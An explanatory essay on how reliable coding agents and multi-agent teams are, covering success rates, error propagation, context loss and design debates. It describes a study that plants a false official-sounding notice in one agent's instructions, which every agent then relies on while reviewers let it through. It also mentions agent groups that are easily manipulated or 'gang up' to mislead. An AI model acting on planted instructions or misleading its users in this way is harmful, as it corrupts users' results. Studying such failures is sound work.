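OpenAI's researchers hand work to coding agents throughout the day, and the company estimates how often the agents finish without help. These estimates cover long tasks and current models, but they measure success rather than consistency. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results from the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

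| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had done seven months earlier, in March, on tasks half as long. That improvement is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend, and there is no plateau in these numbers. But the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents did not finish alone fell only from 77% to 54%, or by less than a third. This is a small improvement on Rabanser and colleagues' scale, where progress means cutting failures tenfold.

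OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the figures don't isolate improvements in the models. If researchers learned which tasks agents do well and delegated more of them, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. The rate would understate the models' improvement if researchers delegated harder work as their trust grew.

OpenAI's method adds some uncertainty. In the September instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so those figures may not be comparable with September's.

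Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching a training run for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the other 75% of the coding tasks as failures, which probably overstates the problem because that share includes any task an agent finished after a researcher corrected it.

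A team can use such a difference even if the averages never improve, by letting agents monitor training runs alone and assigning a person to follow the serving code. The figures don't show whether agents behave like Agent A or Agent B within each kind of work. To find out, OpenAI would have to give its agents the same task several times, and a researcher who already has a working answer has little reason to repeat the task.

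## Whether chained agents enlarge or correct each other's errors

The success rates that METR and OpenAI report are for agents that do most of a task alone. In a chain, each agent also inherits the mistakes of the agents before it. It may build on a mistake, reduce it or fix it, and the chain's reliability depends partly on which of these happens most often.

Amplification means an error grows as it passes along the chain, either because it causes further errors or because more agents rely on it. Attenuation means the error shrinks but does not disappear. Correction means an agent replaces the error with the truth.

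A single run can enlarge one error, correct another and soften a third. Suppose the researcher agent in the pump chain makes three mistakes in its notes. It records profit as $44 million instead of $34 million. It calls the company the largest pump maker in its market, when it is the third largest. And it lists the four quarters' revenue correctly but adds them up wrong. The analyst uses the profit figure to calculate the profit margin and a forecast for next year, so those are wrong too. It also re-adds the quarterly revenue and corrects the total. The writer finds no market figures to support "the largest" and changes it to "one of the largest", which is vaguer but less wrong.

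Studies disagree about whether chained agents mainly enlarge or correct each other's errors, largely because they measure different things. Some score how well the text matches known facts, some count the agents that repeat an error, and some count failed tasks.

### Fewer unsupported claims, slightly fewer facts

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, tracked individual claims through 500 chains of agents. A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported. The chains answered questions on ten topics, such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Half the chains had two agents and half had three. The agents used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each agent read the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. It had no documents to check, so it could correct mistakes only from what it had learned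 in training.

To score an answer, software split it into single claims and compared each one with a list of verified facts on the topic. A claim with no close match counted as fully unsupported. A language model also judged each claim, and the hallucination score combined the two results on a scale from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.272 doesn't mean that 27% of the claims were false. A false claim can also closely resemble a verified fact, as "revenue rose 10%" resembles "revenue fell 10%".

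In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. But factual accuracy, which measures agreement with the verified facts, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Both scores changed less in the two-agent chains, where hallucination fell from 0.413 to 0.345 and accuracy from 0.795 to 0.790.

The fate of individual claims helps explain this.

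| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Still wrong | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| True, but then distorted or removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Changed into a different claim | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Correction was the most common outcome, and amplification was fairly rare. The table omits true claims that stayed true, so its percentages cover only the claims that went through one of these changes. Deleting or softening a doubtful claim lowers the hallucination score without adding a fact, and some agents also removed true claims.

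The average hallucination score and accuracy can fall together. Suppose a first draft makes ten claims. Eight match a verified fact and score 0.2 each for hallucination, because the match is never perfect. The other two are false and score 1. The average is 0.36, and accuracy is eight out of ten, or 0.80. The next agent hedges the two false claims, which lowers their scores to 0.5, and cuts one true claim to save space. The average falls to 0.27 and accuracy to seven out of nine, or 0.78.

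A serious weakness of the main runs is that GPT-5.3 seems to have always gone first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama third. GPT-5.3's average score across all its answers is identical to the average for first agents, and Llama's is identical to the average for third agents. The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 could therefore come from the extra rounds of revision, or simply from Llama writing more cautiously than GPT-5.3.

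Jamshidi and colleagues also ran the three models in all six possible orders, which helps separate the two explanations.

| Last model | Final hallucination score (two orders) | Final factual accuracy (two orders) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

GPT-5.3's hallucination score averaged 0.422 when it wrote first and 0.332 when it wrote last. This drop is about 60% of the original one, so most of the improvement seems to come from revising earlier answers and the rest from the choice of last model. GPT-5.3's accuracy was about 0.79 in both positions, so the original fall in accuracy from 0.789 to 0.769 may reflect Llama's writing more than any general loss from passing text along a chain.

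The final score also depends on the scoring method. It rose from 0.272 to 0.338 when Jamshidi and colleagues left out the step that splits answers into claims. They also compared the chain with a single agent that could read relevant documents. In both sets of results reported for that agent, it had a higher hallucination score than the chain but also higher accuracy (0.798 or 0.815). A team that wants a report with more correct facts might do better to give one agent good sources than to add two agents without sources.

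### A false notice that reviewers let through

An error spreads much more easily if it looks like an instruction. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) edited the first agent's instructions to include a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source. They then counted how many agents in the team relied on the notice, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it.

Researchers tested six popular frameworks with three or four agents each. In LangChain and MetaGPT, the agents worked in sequence. In CrewAI and LangGraph, a central agent directed the others, and in AutoGen and CAMEL, all the agents read a shared conversation. The notice reached every agent in every run in five of the six frameworks. In LangChain, it reached 89% of agents on average. Several teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the notice from spreading.

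This result and the seemingly opposite one from Jamshidi and colleagues involve very different kinds of error. A model's training may cover the fact that photosynthesis takes place in chloroplasts, but it can't cover where a company keeps its data. The only text on that subject was an instruction, which the model had no basis for rejecting. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, without making it sound official, it rarely affected the final output, except in MetaGPT on multi-step calculation problems, where it did so 47% of the time.

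How far an error spreads also depends on which agent makes it. The spread rate was 100% in both CrewAI and LangGraph when the error began with the central agent, but 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when it began with another agent. In these frameworks, a worker's mistake reaches other agents only if the central agent passes it on, so the central agent can filter out workers' errors but spreads its own to everyone.

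Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model from the study of epidemics. Let s_i(t) be the chance that agent i relies on the error in round t. In the next round, the chance is

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π_j (1 − β × s_j(t))]

Here β is the chance that an agent adopts the error from reading one affected agent's output, δ is the chance that an affected agent drops it, and the product covers all the agents whose output agent i reads. With β = 0.37, an agent that reads the output of two affected agents has a 60% chance of adopting the error, and one that reads the output of four has an 84% chance. An agent is therefore more likely to adopt an error that several others repeat, even if they all got it from the same source.

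Under the model's warning rule, an error should grow at first if β × ρ is greater than δ. Here ρ, the spectral radius, measures how strongly the pattern of who reads whom can multiply a small disturbance. For five agents that all read each other, ρ is 4. With the values fitted to such a team, β × ρ is 1.48 and δ is 0.025, so the rule predicts rapid growth.

The rule fails for a one-way chain, where ρ is zero because no agent's output comes back to it. The rule therefore predicts no growth, yet in a test with a five-agent chain, a planted codeword reached 92% of the agents. An error can do damage without circulating if each agent passes it to the next. Xie and colleagues themselves call the rule a heuristic, and the pump team shouldn't be reassured by it.

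These tests measure how readily agents copy text more than how often they catch mistakes, because the codeword had no meaning and no agent had a reason to remove it. The near-zero values of δ therefore don't show that agents almost never correct each other.

The paper also argues that errors become harder to correct with time. When someone intervened at step 2, the agents had produced an average of one round of affected work, compared with 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. The claim is plausible because later agents build on earlier work. But the measure counts only the affected work produced before the intervention, so it would rise with time even if late corrections were as easy as early ones.

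### One bad input or a shared one

An agent can correct another agent's mistake only if something else it reads or knows contradicts that mistake. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested this by changing facts in the background text for questions that require several documents. They gave the altered text either to a single agent or to every agent that read the shared input. They used three Qwen models with 9 to 122 billion parameters, in six arrangements that included a simple sequence, a vote, a debate and a team with a central agent.

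An error in one agent's input lowered the accuracy of the final answers by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. The same error in the input shared by all agents lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points. The largest model was the most accurate without the errors, but it lost 21 to 33 points when all its agents read the altered text.

Part of this is unavoidable, because a team can't recover a fact that none of its agents knows or can read. But it limits how much agreement between agents counts as evidence. Four agents that check the same faulty page will agree, but their agreement adds no evidence beyond the page itself. If the pump company's annual report had a misprint, adding more agents that read only that report would not help, but adding one that read the quarterly statements might.

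The agents' arrangement also affected how much accuracy fell. With the 14-billion-parameter model and an error in the shared input, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when the agents formed a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% when they worked in rounds with feedback.

### Predicting the final change from each agent's response

Yu and colleagues used these experiments to build REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), a model that uses measurements of individual agents to predict how strongly the whole team will react to an error.

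1. Run the team twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error. A language model then compares the two runs at each agent. It scores how much the agent's input changed and how much its output changed, from 0 to 1, for four kinds of error: factual errors, hallucinations, departures from the sources, and irrelevance to the task.
2. Repeat this for many questions, and fit two tables of numbers for each agent. The first, A, estimates how changes in the original text and in other agents' messages alter what the agent reads. The second, M, estimates how a change in what it reads alters what it writes.
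3. Take a new question with a planted error and measure only the change at the point where the error enters.
4. Follow the workflow from there. At each agent, multiply the incoming change by A and then by M, and pass the predicted result to the next agent. If an agent reads messages from several others, add up their effects.
5. Compare the predicted change in the final answer with the actual one.

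For a simple sequence of three agents, the predicted change in the final answer is

y = M₃A₃M₂A₂M₁A₁z

where z is the change at the start. With one kind of error and one number for each agent, this is ordinary multiplication. Suppose the pump chain's notes contain an error of size 1. The analyst passes on 0.9 of any change it receives, the writer 0.5 and the reviewer 0.8. The predicted change in the report is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the chain attenuates the error. If the writer also reads the notes directly and responds to them with a strength of 0.3, that adds a second path worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, for a total of 0.60. Extra context can help a writer notice missing facts, but it is also another way for a mistake to get in.

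REPA defines the team's susceptibility as the size of the final change relative to the planted one. To test the predictions, Yu and colleagues ranked many combinations of workflow, error and starting point by predicted and by measured susceptibility. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. REPA averaged 0.84 across the three models, compared with 0.47 for direct regression, which estimates the final change from the planted one without accounting for the agents in between.

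REPA is much better at ranking workflows than at predicting the size of their errors. Its average prediction error was about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for direct regression. In a wider test on ten topics, its rank correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. A team could use it to decide which workflow to worry about first, but not to forecast how wrong a report will be.

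The comparison with direct regression also gives REPA an advantage. The regression pooled errors that entered at one agent with errors that entered everywhere, while REPA took account of where each error entered. That difference alone had a large effect on accuracy, so a separate regression for each entry point might have narrowed the gap. The model that scored the changes also received a description of the planted error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence. The description could still have influenced the scores that both methods had to predict.

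Susceptibility measures how much the final text changed, not the failure rate, and a changed text may still give the correct answer. REPA also can't represent an agent whose correction cancels out an error arriving by another path, because it only models changes that shrink, grow or add up.

A related method estimates which agent needs repair by taking the decline in each agent's work and subtracting the part that declines at earlier agents would explain. Yu and colleagues tested it by making one or two agents return only a placeholder and then allowing one repair. Accuracy fell from about 32% to 17% with the faults and recovered to about 31% when the method chose the repair. This is a fairly easy test, because an agent that returns only a placeholder is easier to identify than one that leaves out a footnote.

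### When a team does better than one agent

Teams of agents can also fail for reasons other than passing on errors. Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google and MIT, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every arrangement had the same tools and about the same total reasoning budget.

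In an independent team, three agents work alone and the software joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs the agents and combines their work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents talk to each other.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% (+9%) | Independent (−35%) |
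| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | 35.0% (+2%) | Centralised (−19%) |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 51.1% (−2%) | Independent (−15%) |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (−39%) | Independent (−70%) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (+6%) | Independent (−11%) |

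The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the single agent. The 80.8% gain in finance is a rise of 28 percentage points, and the 70% loss in planning is a fall of 40 points, from 56.8% to 17.0%. Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

The financial questions split easily into parts. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent must do all this in sequence and may run out of steps before it has looked widely enough.

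Crafting an item in Minecraft usually requires only a few steps in a fixed order. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and makes the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. Because the budget was fixed, messages about the plan used up some of what was available for carrying it out. A team with a larger budget might lose less.

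The pump report involves both kinds of work. Searching the annual report, the quarterly statements and the trade press can happen in parallel, but calculating growth requires the right revenue figures first.

### Is there a limit at 45%?

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents brings diminishing or negative returns once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. An agent that already does well leaves less for others to fix, while the overhead of coordinating them stays the same. If the threshold holds, teams will be useful for fewer tasks as models improve, unless people also give them harder work.

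The threshold comes from a statistical model that predicts a system's success rate from 19 features, such as the quality of its language model and the number of tools and agents. In that model, the benefit of extra agents reaches zero when single-agent success is 0.17 standard deviations above average, or about 45%. In a closer check on the software-repair and command-line benchmarks, the threshold was right 94% of the time about whether teams would help.

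Later models also fit the pattern that teams tend to help weaker models more. On web research, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% with its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%.

The statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark are not independent. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for this dependence, the feature that describes the threshold was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). They call the effect their most robust finding because a different feature stayed significant, but that feature shows only that teams tend to do well where single agents do well. WorkBench is an exception to the threshold, because debating agents improved on a single-agent success rate of 63%. The safest reading is that a strong single agent is a reason to doubt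 that a team will help, and that 45% is a rough guide.

### What the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 measure

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures can't mean that teams fail that many times as often as a single agent. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed on every task would fail only about 1.9 times as often.

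The paper defines two error factors. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The trace-level factor uses the text of the agents' traces to estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors.

| Arrangement | Average success | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
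| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

The third column gives the ratio of the average failure rates. Kim and colleagues give a slightly higher range for the task-level factor, about 1.1 to 1.3. By either calculation, independent teams fail more often, but by less than a third. Decentralised teams had the highest success rate despite the second-highest trace-level factor, so the trace-level factor is a poor predictor of which team will complete the task.

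It isn't clear what the factor of 17.2 measures. The agents in an independent team never communicate, so one agent's mistake can't mislead another, and Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures for these teams in a separate count of error types. They attribute the high factor to the absence of any check for mistakes before the software joins the answers. That is a reasonable explanation of why these teams do badly, but it doesn't explain how an error becomes 17 times as large.

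In centralised teams, which have an orchestrator, agents left out a fact they had already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% in independent teams. They contradicted themselves in 9.1% of cases, compared with 16.8% in independent teams. Teams whose agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, but they did not complete more tasks. Cleaner text also didn't guarantee a better result in the cascades that Jamshidi and colleagues studied.

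### What an R² of 0.373 implies

The model by Kim and colleagues accounts for 37% of the variation in success rates, based on a cross-validated R² of 0.373. R² measures how much better a statistical model's predictions are than guessing the average every time, where 0 means no better and 1 means perfect. Cross-validation means fitting the model to part of the data and testing it on the rest, so that it can't score well by memorising the answers. The model's typical error is about 79% as large as the error from always guessing the average.

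Most of that 37% has little to do with how agents coordinate. A simpler version of the model that used only the quality of the language model, the number of tools and the number of agents had an R² of 0.360. Adding the single agent's success rate and all the measures of coordination, including the error factors, raised it by only 0.013. The R² varied far more than that across parts of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The error factors also take just one value for each arrangement of agents, so the model cannot separate their effect from other differences between arrangements, such as those between a debate and an orchestrator.

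The formula was better at choosing between arrangements than at predicting success rates. It identified the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, compared with 20% for a random choice. But in the web research test, it wrongly predicted that a hybrid team would do best for each of the three newer language models. A developer with a new language model should run a small comparison on real tasks rather than rely on the formula.

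### Whether agents leave the checking to others

Teams of people sometimes overlook a problem because each person assumes someone else will deal with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Agents might do the same if their instructions mention that another agent will check the work. Reviewers let the false notice through in the tests by Xie and colleagues. Those tests can't show whether diffusion of responsibility was the reason, because they did not compare how carefully an agent checks alone and in a team.

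Adding a second reviewer could make a chain less reliable if each reviewer makes less effort because the other is there. Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of errors and misses 20%. Two such reviewers working independently would miss only 4%. But if each makes half the effort and catches only 40%, together they would miss 36%, which is more than one reviewer would miss alone at full effort.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but that naming one agent as the safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. Their study concerned safe behaviour rather than factual accuracy, so these measures may not work as well for wrong numbers. They are easy to try, though, since each requires only a change to the agents' instructions. The pump team could make its reviewer responsible for every figure in the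 report, but it would also have to give the reviewer access to the annual report.

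## What is lost where an agent's context ends

An agent can lack information it needs because another agent never passed it on or because the software dropped it while summarising a long history. The model can also overlook or misuse information that is in its context. Passing on more text can help when information is missing, but a longer context can make the model more likely to overlook things, so a team needs to know which kind of loss it is dealing with.

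### One instruction on its way through the pump chain

Suppose the person who orders the pump report asks for it to leave out sales from businesses the company bought this year. The researcher reads this instruction and plans to find total revenue and the revenue of the business bought in January, then subtract the second from the first. If the chain follows the instruction, the report will show a 5% fall in sales.

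The instruction can disappear at several points on the way.

| What happens | What the agent then has | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's context fills up and the software summarises it badly | "Report on sales growth. Revenue went from $400 million to $440 million. Next: read quarterly statements." | The researcher reads the statements for total revenue and stops looking for the January purchase |
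| The summary is good, but the notes to the analyst contain only findings | Both revenue figures and the $60 million from the purchase, without the instruction | The analyst calculates growth of 10% |
| The analyst gets the request and every page the researcher read | Everything, with the instruction hundreds of pages before the figures | The analyst may still use the headline revenue |

After the bad summary, the rest of the plan still looks sensible. The researcher goes on to the quarterly statements as intended, but its context no longer includes the reason for reading them. In the second case, the notes contain every number the analyst needs, so they would pass a check for missing facts. The reviewer sees the original request and might flag that the 10% could include purchases, but it doesn't have the figures to correct the number.

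A simple precaution is to store the user's instruction word for word outside the history and have the software add it to every agent's input. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan for a similar reason. But saving the plan "read the quarterly statements" would not have helped here, because it leaves out what the researcher was supposed to look for.

### What agents fail to pass on

When Anthropic built its research system, the lead agent at first gave its helpers short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One helper investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others ran the same searches on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each helper an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

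Information can also be lost on its way back up to the orchestrator. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the orchestrator as a bottleneck. If an agent that checks code for security finds a flaw that matters to the agent checking the code's overall design, the orchestrator has to recognize the connection and forward the finding. Important details are often lost after several such handoffs. A shared store that all the agents can read and write lets them exchange findings without going through the orchestrator, but they may duplicate work or keep responding to each other's notes without making progress.

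Better models have not removed the problem. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that an agent that starts other agents behaves as if they could read everything it has read, and that the new agents do not send back their discoveries for others to use unless developers work on this specifically. Yan, who works at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, thinks this is because models' training never required such communication.

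Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents cooperate efficiently when each treats the others as tools, with a defined request and a defined reply, but do worse as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. In one experiment, the researchers divided the key facts of a problem among several agents. Even the best groups picked the right option only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the facts, according to *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the study. Each group collectively had all the facts, so better research would not have helped. Making the agents more sceptical led them to suppress correct objections, while keeping them open-minded made them easier to manipulate.

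An agent sometimes acts before reading a message it has received. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026), agents placed group food orders for several users. Blocking an agent from ordering until it had read its messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning them without the block.

### What summaries leave out

A long run eventually fills the context. The software can then cut off the oldest text or use a model to replace it with a summary, and developers call this summarizing compaction. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) suggests a separate model dedicated to compressing the history into key details, events and decisions. Yan warns that this is hard to get right because a team must first work out which information is key in its field. Cognition has trained its own small model to do this.

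A summary has to leave things out before anyone knows what later steps will need. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) gives a code example in which a customer reports that an order isn't working. A helper agent reads the order history, which is more than 2,000 tokens long, and gives the support agent a summary of 50 to 100 tokens with little beyond the order's status and date. This keeps the support agent's context short, but if the fault came from a part bought in an earlier order, the support agent would not find out.

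Anthropic recommends this design when most of the retrieved text is irrelevant and developers can state clearly what to extract. It also reports that compaction now lets single agents work for much longer. Neither Yan nor Anthropic measures how often a summary drops something important. A team could measure this on its own system by placing an instruction early in a long run, letting the software summarise, and checking whether the summary still contains the instruction. The test would need many different instructions, since a summariser may reliably keep deadlines but often drop exceptions.

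### What models overlook in a long context

A long context can make a model do worse even if nothing is missing from that context. Du and colleagues (2025) found that models perform worse as the input gets longer, even when they retrieve the relevant facts perfectly and the added text is only blank space. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, cites their work and asks which abilities fail first when a run gets long or a developer adds text to it.

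Serval gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a ledger task of 400 steps. At each step the model received a record with a four-character code, two whole numbers and a random token, and had to write one line in reply. The task tests three abilities:

- **Counting.** The line starts with the number of records so far, so the model only has to add one to its previous answer.
- **Local processing.** The model copies the code in capitals and adds the two numbers, for which it needs only the current record.
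- **Recognising duplicates.** If the code has appeared before, the model must write "DOUBLON", French for duplicate, instead. Repeats came 5, 40, 150 or 300 steps after the original.

The model answered without reasoning first, and its earlier answers, including mistakes, stayed in the history. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two computers.

With no added text, the model never lost count in 8,000 steps on either computer. On the first computer, it made local errors at a steady rate of about 0.4% per step. The chance of its first duplicate error at each step (the hazard rate) rose from 0.19% in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second.

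That rise came from distant repeats, which by design could appear only late, and from false alarms, in which the model mistook a new code for an old one. False alarms went from one in the first half to 39 in the second. The model missed nearby repeats about as often late in the run as early on (4 of 100, compared with 7 of 120), so the rise does not mean that it got worse at the same task. Distance can't fully explain the errors, because the model missed 20 of 80 repeats at 150 steps but only 8 of 80 at 300.

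Serval then inserted a block of text before every message. These are the results from the second computer.

| Added text | Runs in which the model lost count | Local errors per step | Hazard rate for duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 0.77% | 0.39% |
| Irrelevant text | 20 of 20 | 0.58% | 0.48% |
| List of codes already seen | 20 of 20 | 0.57% | 0.19% |
| The rules of the task | 6 of 8 | 0.69% | 14% |

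The irrelevant text made the model lose count in every run but had no clear effect on local processing. The list of codes reduced mistakes about duplicates, as Serval intended, cutting their total by about three quarters. But it also made the model lose count sooner, typically at step 18, compared with step 114 for the irrelevant text. Every run that repeated the rules had a mistake about duplicates within 25 steps, even though repeating them looks like the safest addition.

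Total length can't explain the lost counts. At step 100 the irrelevant text made the prompt only about 14% longer, and in runs without added text the count was still correct at step 400, when the prompt was far longer. The relevance of the list doesn't seem to matter either. Serval suspected that its content was to blame, but the model lost count in 19 of 20 runs with either the original list or one of the same form made up of codes that never occurred in the ledger. The added block may interrupt the pattern of earlier lines that the model was continuing, but Serval's experiments don't establish this.

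### Why one correction may not be enough

Laban and colleagues (2025), whom Serval also cites, report that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation. The ledger is a very simple version of this problem. When Serval changed one of the model's past answers so that its count was ten too high, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the model continued one particular error instead of making more errors in general.

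When the software stated the correct count before every later message, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs. The reminder also counteracted the irrelevant text.

| Added before each message (200 steps) | Runs in which the model lost count |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | 15 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text and a neutral sentence as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text and the correct count | 0 of 20 |

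A single reminder after the first mistake was much less dependable. Of the 15 runs that needed one, the count then stayed correct to the end in four, never became correct again in five, and in most of the others was corrected but later became wrong again. If a user corrects an agent once in the middle of a long run, the old mistake may therefore return a few steps later. Starting a new run with a corrected brief could be safer, because the history would no longer contain the wrong answer.

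The reminder worked because Serval's software always had the right count. A real team needs a source it can trust, such as a database that records how many invoices the agent has processed. Such a source is easy to set up for a count or a balance, but harder for the reasons behind a plan.

These results come from one small model that did not reason before answering. Larger versions of Qwen3 recognised duplicates far better. Over the same part of the run, the hazard rate was 1.3% for Qwen3-8B, 0.16% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.05% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Serval did not test added text on the larger models or on any reasoning model, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. Developers still run into the general problem. In April 2026 Yan described "context rot", in which a model's decisions get worse as its context grows, as well documented.

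### Cognition and Anthropic on splitting the work

In June 2025, Cognition and Anthropic published what looked like opposite advice one day apart. Yan, writing for Cognition, argued that teams of agents are fragile because each agent makes decisions the others don't know about. In Yan's example, an orchestrator splits up the job of copying the game Flappy Bird. One agent misunderstands its part and builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., while another builds a bird that doesn't move like the original. Showing both agents the full history prevents the misunderstanding, but their work may still clash in style because neither can see what the other is doing while they work. Yan advised using a single agent with one continuous history unless there is a very good reason not to.

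Anthropic reported that separate contexts let its research system search more widely. A system in which Claude Opus 4 directed Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher on an internal test than Claude Opus 4 alone. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the multi-agent system divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched the companies one at a time and failed.

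Anthropic's often-quoted figure is that a team of agents uses 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. In January 2026 Anthropic estimated that a team uses three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks.

This makes the 90.2% hard to interpret. In Anthropic's own analysis, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research, so the team may have won mainly because it used more tokens. When Kim and colleagues held the token budget roughly equal, their best team beat a single agent by only 9% on a version of that test. Anthropic would reply that the extra tokens would not have fitted into a single agent's context. That is a good argument for using a team on very wide searches, but it applies less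 to a report on a single company.

The two companies were mostly describing different work. Agents that write code can undo each other's decisions, which can't happen when agents only read. Anthropic warned that most coding was a poor fit for teams of agents because the parts depend on each other. Yan approved of the subagents in Anthropic's coding product. At the time, they mainly answered questions and left the writing to the main agent.

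Since then, each company has moved towards the other's position. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) introduced teams in which a lead agent hands parts of a job to others that work in parallel. Cognition's reason is similar to the one Anthropic gave in 2025, that when one agent does everything in a single session, its context fills up and its work gets worse. The lead agent can also read the others' full traces, which partly meets Yan's earlier demand for shared context. In April 2026, Yan wrote that teams work best when several agents contribute ideas but only one writes. Cognition does not follow that rule strictly, since it suggests using Devin's teams to rewrite large codebases, with several agents editing at once, provided they edit independent parts of the code.

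Anthropic has become more cautious about subagents. Its *Building agents* (October 2026) reports on companies that gave each department or type of problem its own subagent. In comparisons across several of these deployments, a single agent that loads extra instructions when needed often did better work, often at lower cost and with less delay. Anthropic would still use subagents for parallel work, when the main agent's context has grown so much that its results measurably suffer, and when the main agent has trouble choosing between its tools or has conflicting instructions. The article gives no figures for these comparisons, which come from a vendor's experience with its customers, but the finding runs against Anthropic's commercial interest in selling more tokens, which makes it a little more credible.

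The case for wide searches has held up better. In the August study, 45 agents with separate contexts and a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. 冷眸 reports that with Claude Mythos Preview they found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, while agents that could not communicate found 21 using about 6.5 million. About half of the 266 were in code that the isolated agents were not told to search. Within the same code, both groups used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups, so the communicating agents missed nine that the isolated agents found.

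The remaining disagreement is about whether a reviewing agent should share the writing agent's context. In January, Anthropic criticised designs in which one agent writes code and another reviews it, because the reviewer doesn't know what the writer tried and rejected. Yan found that review works best when the two agents share no context beforehand. A reviewer without the user's instructions can question a bad instruction, and its short context leaves it more attentive. Cognition's reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, and about 58% of these bugs are severe.

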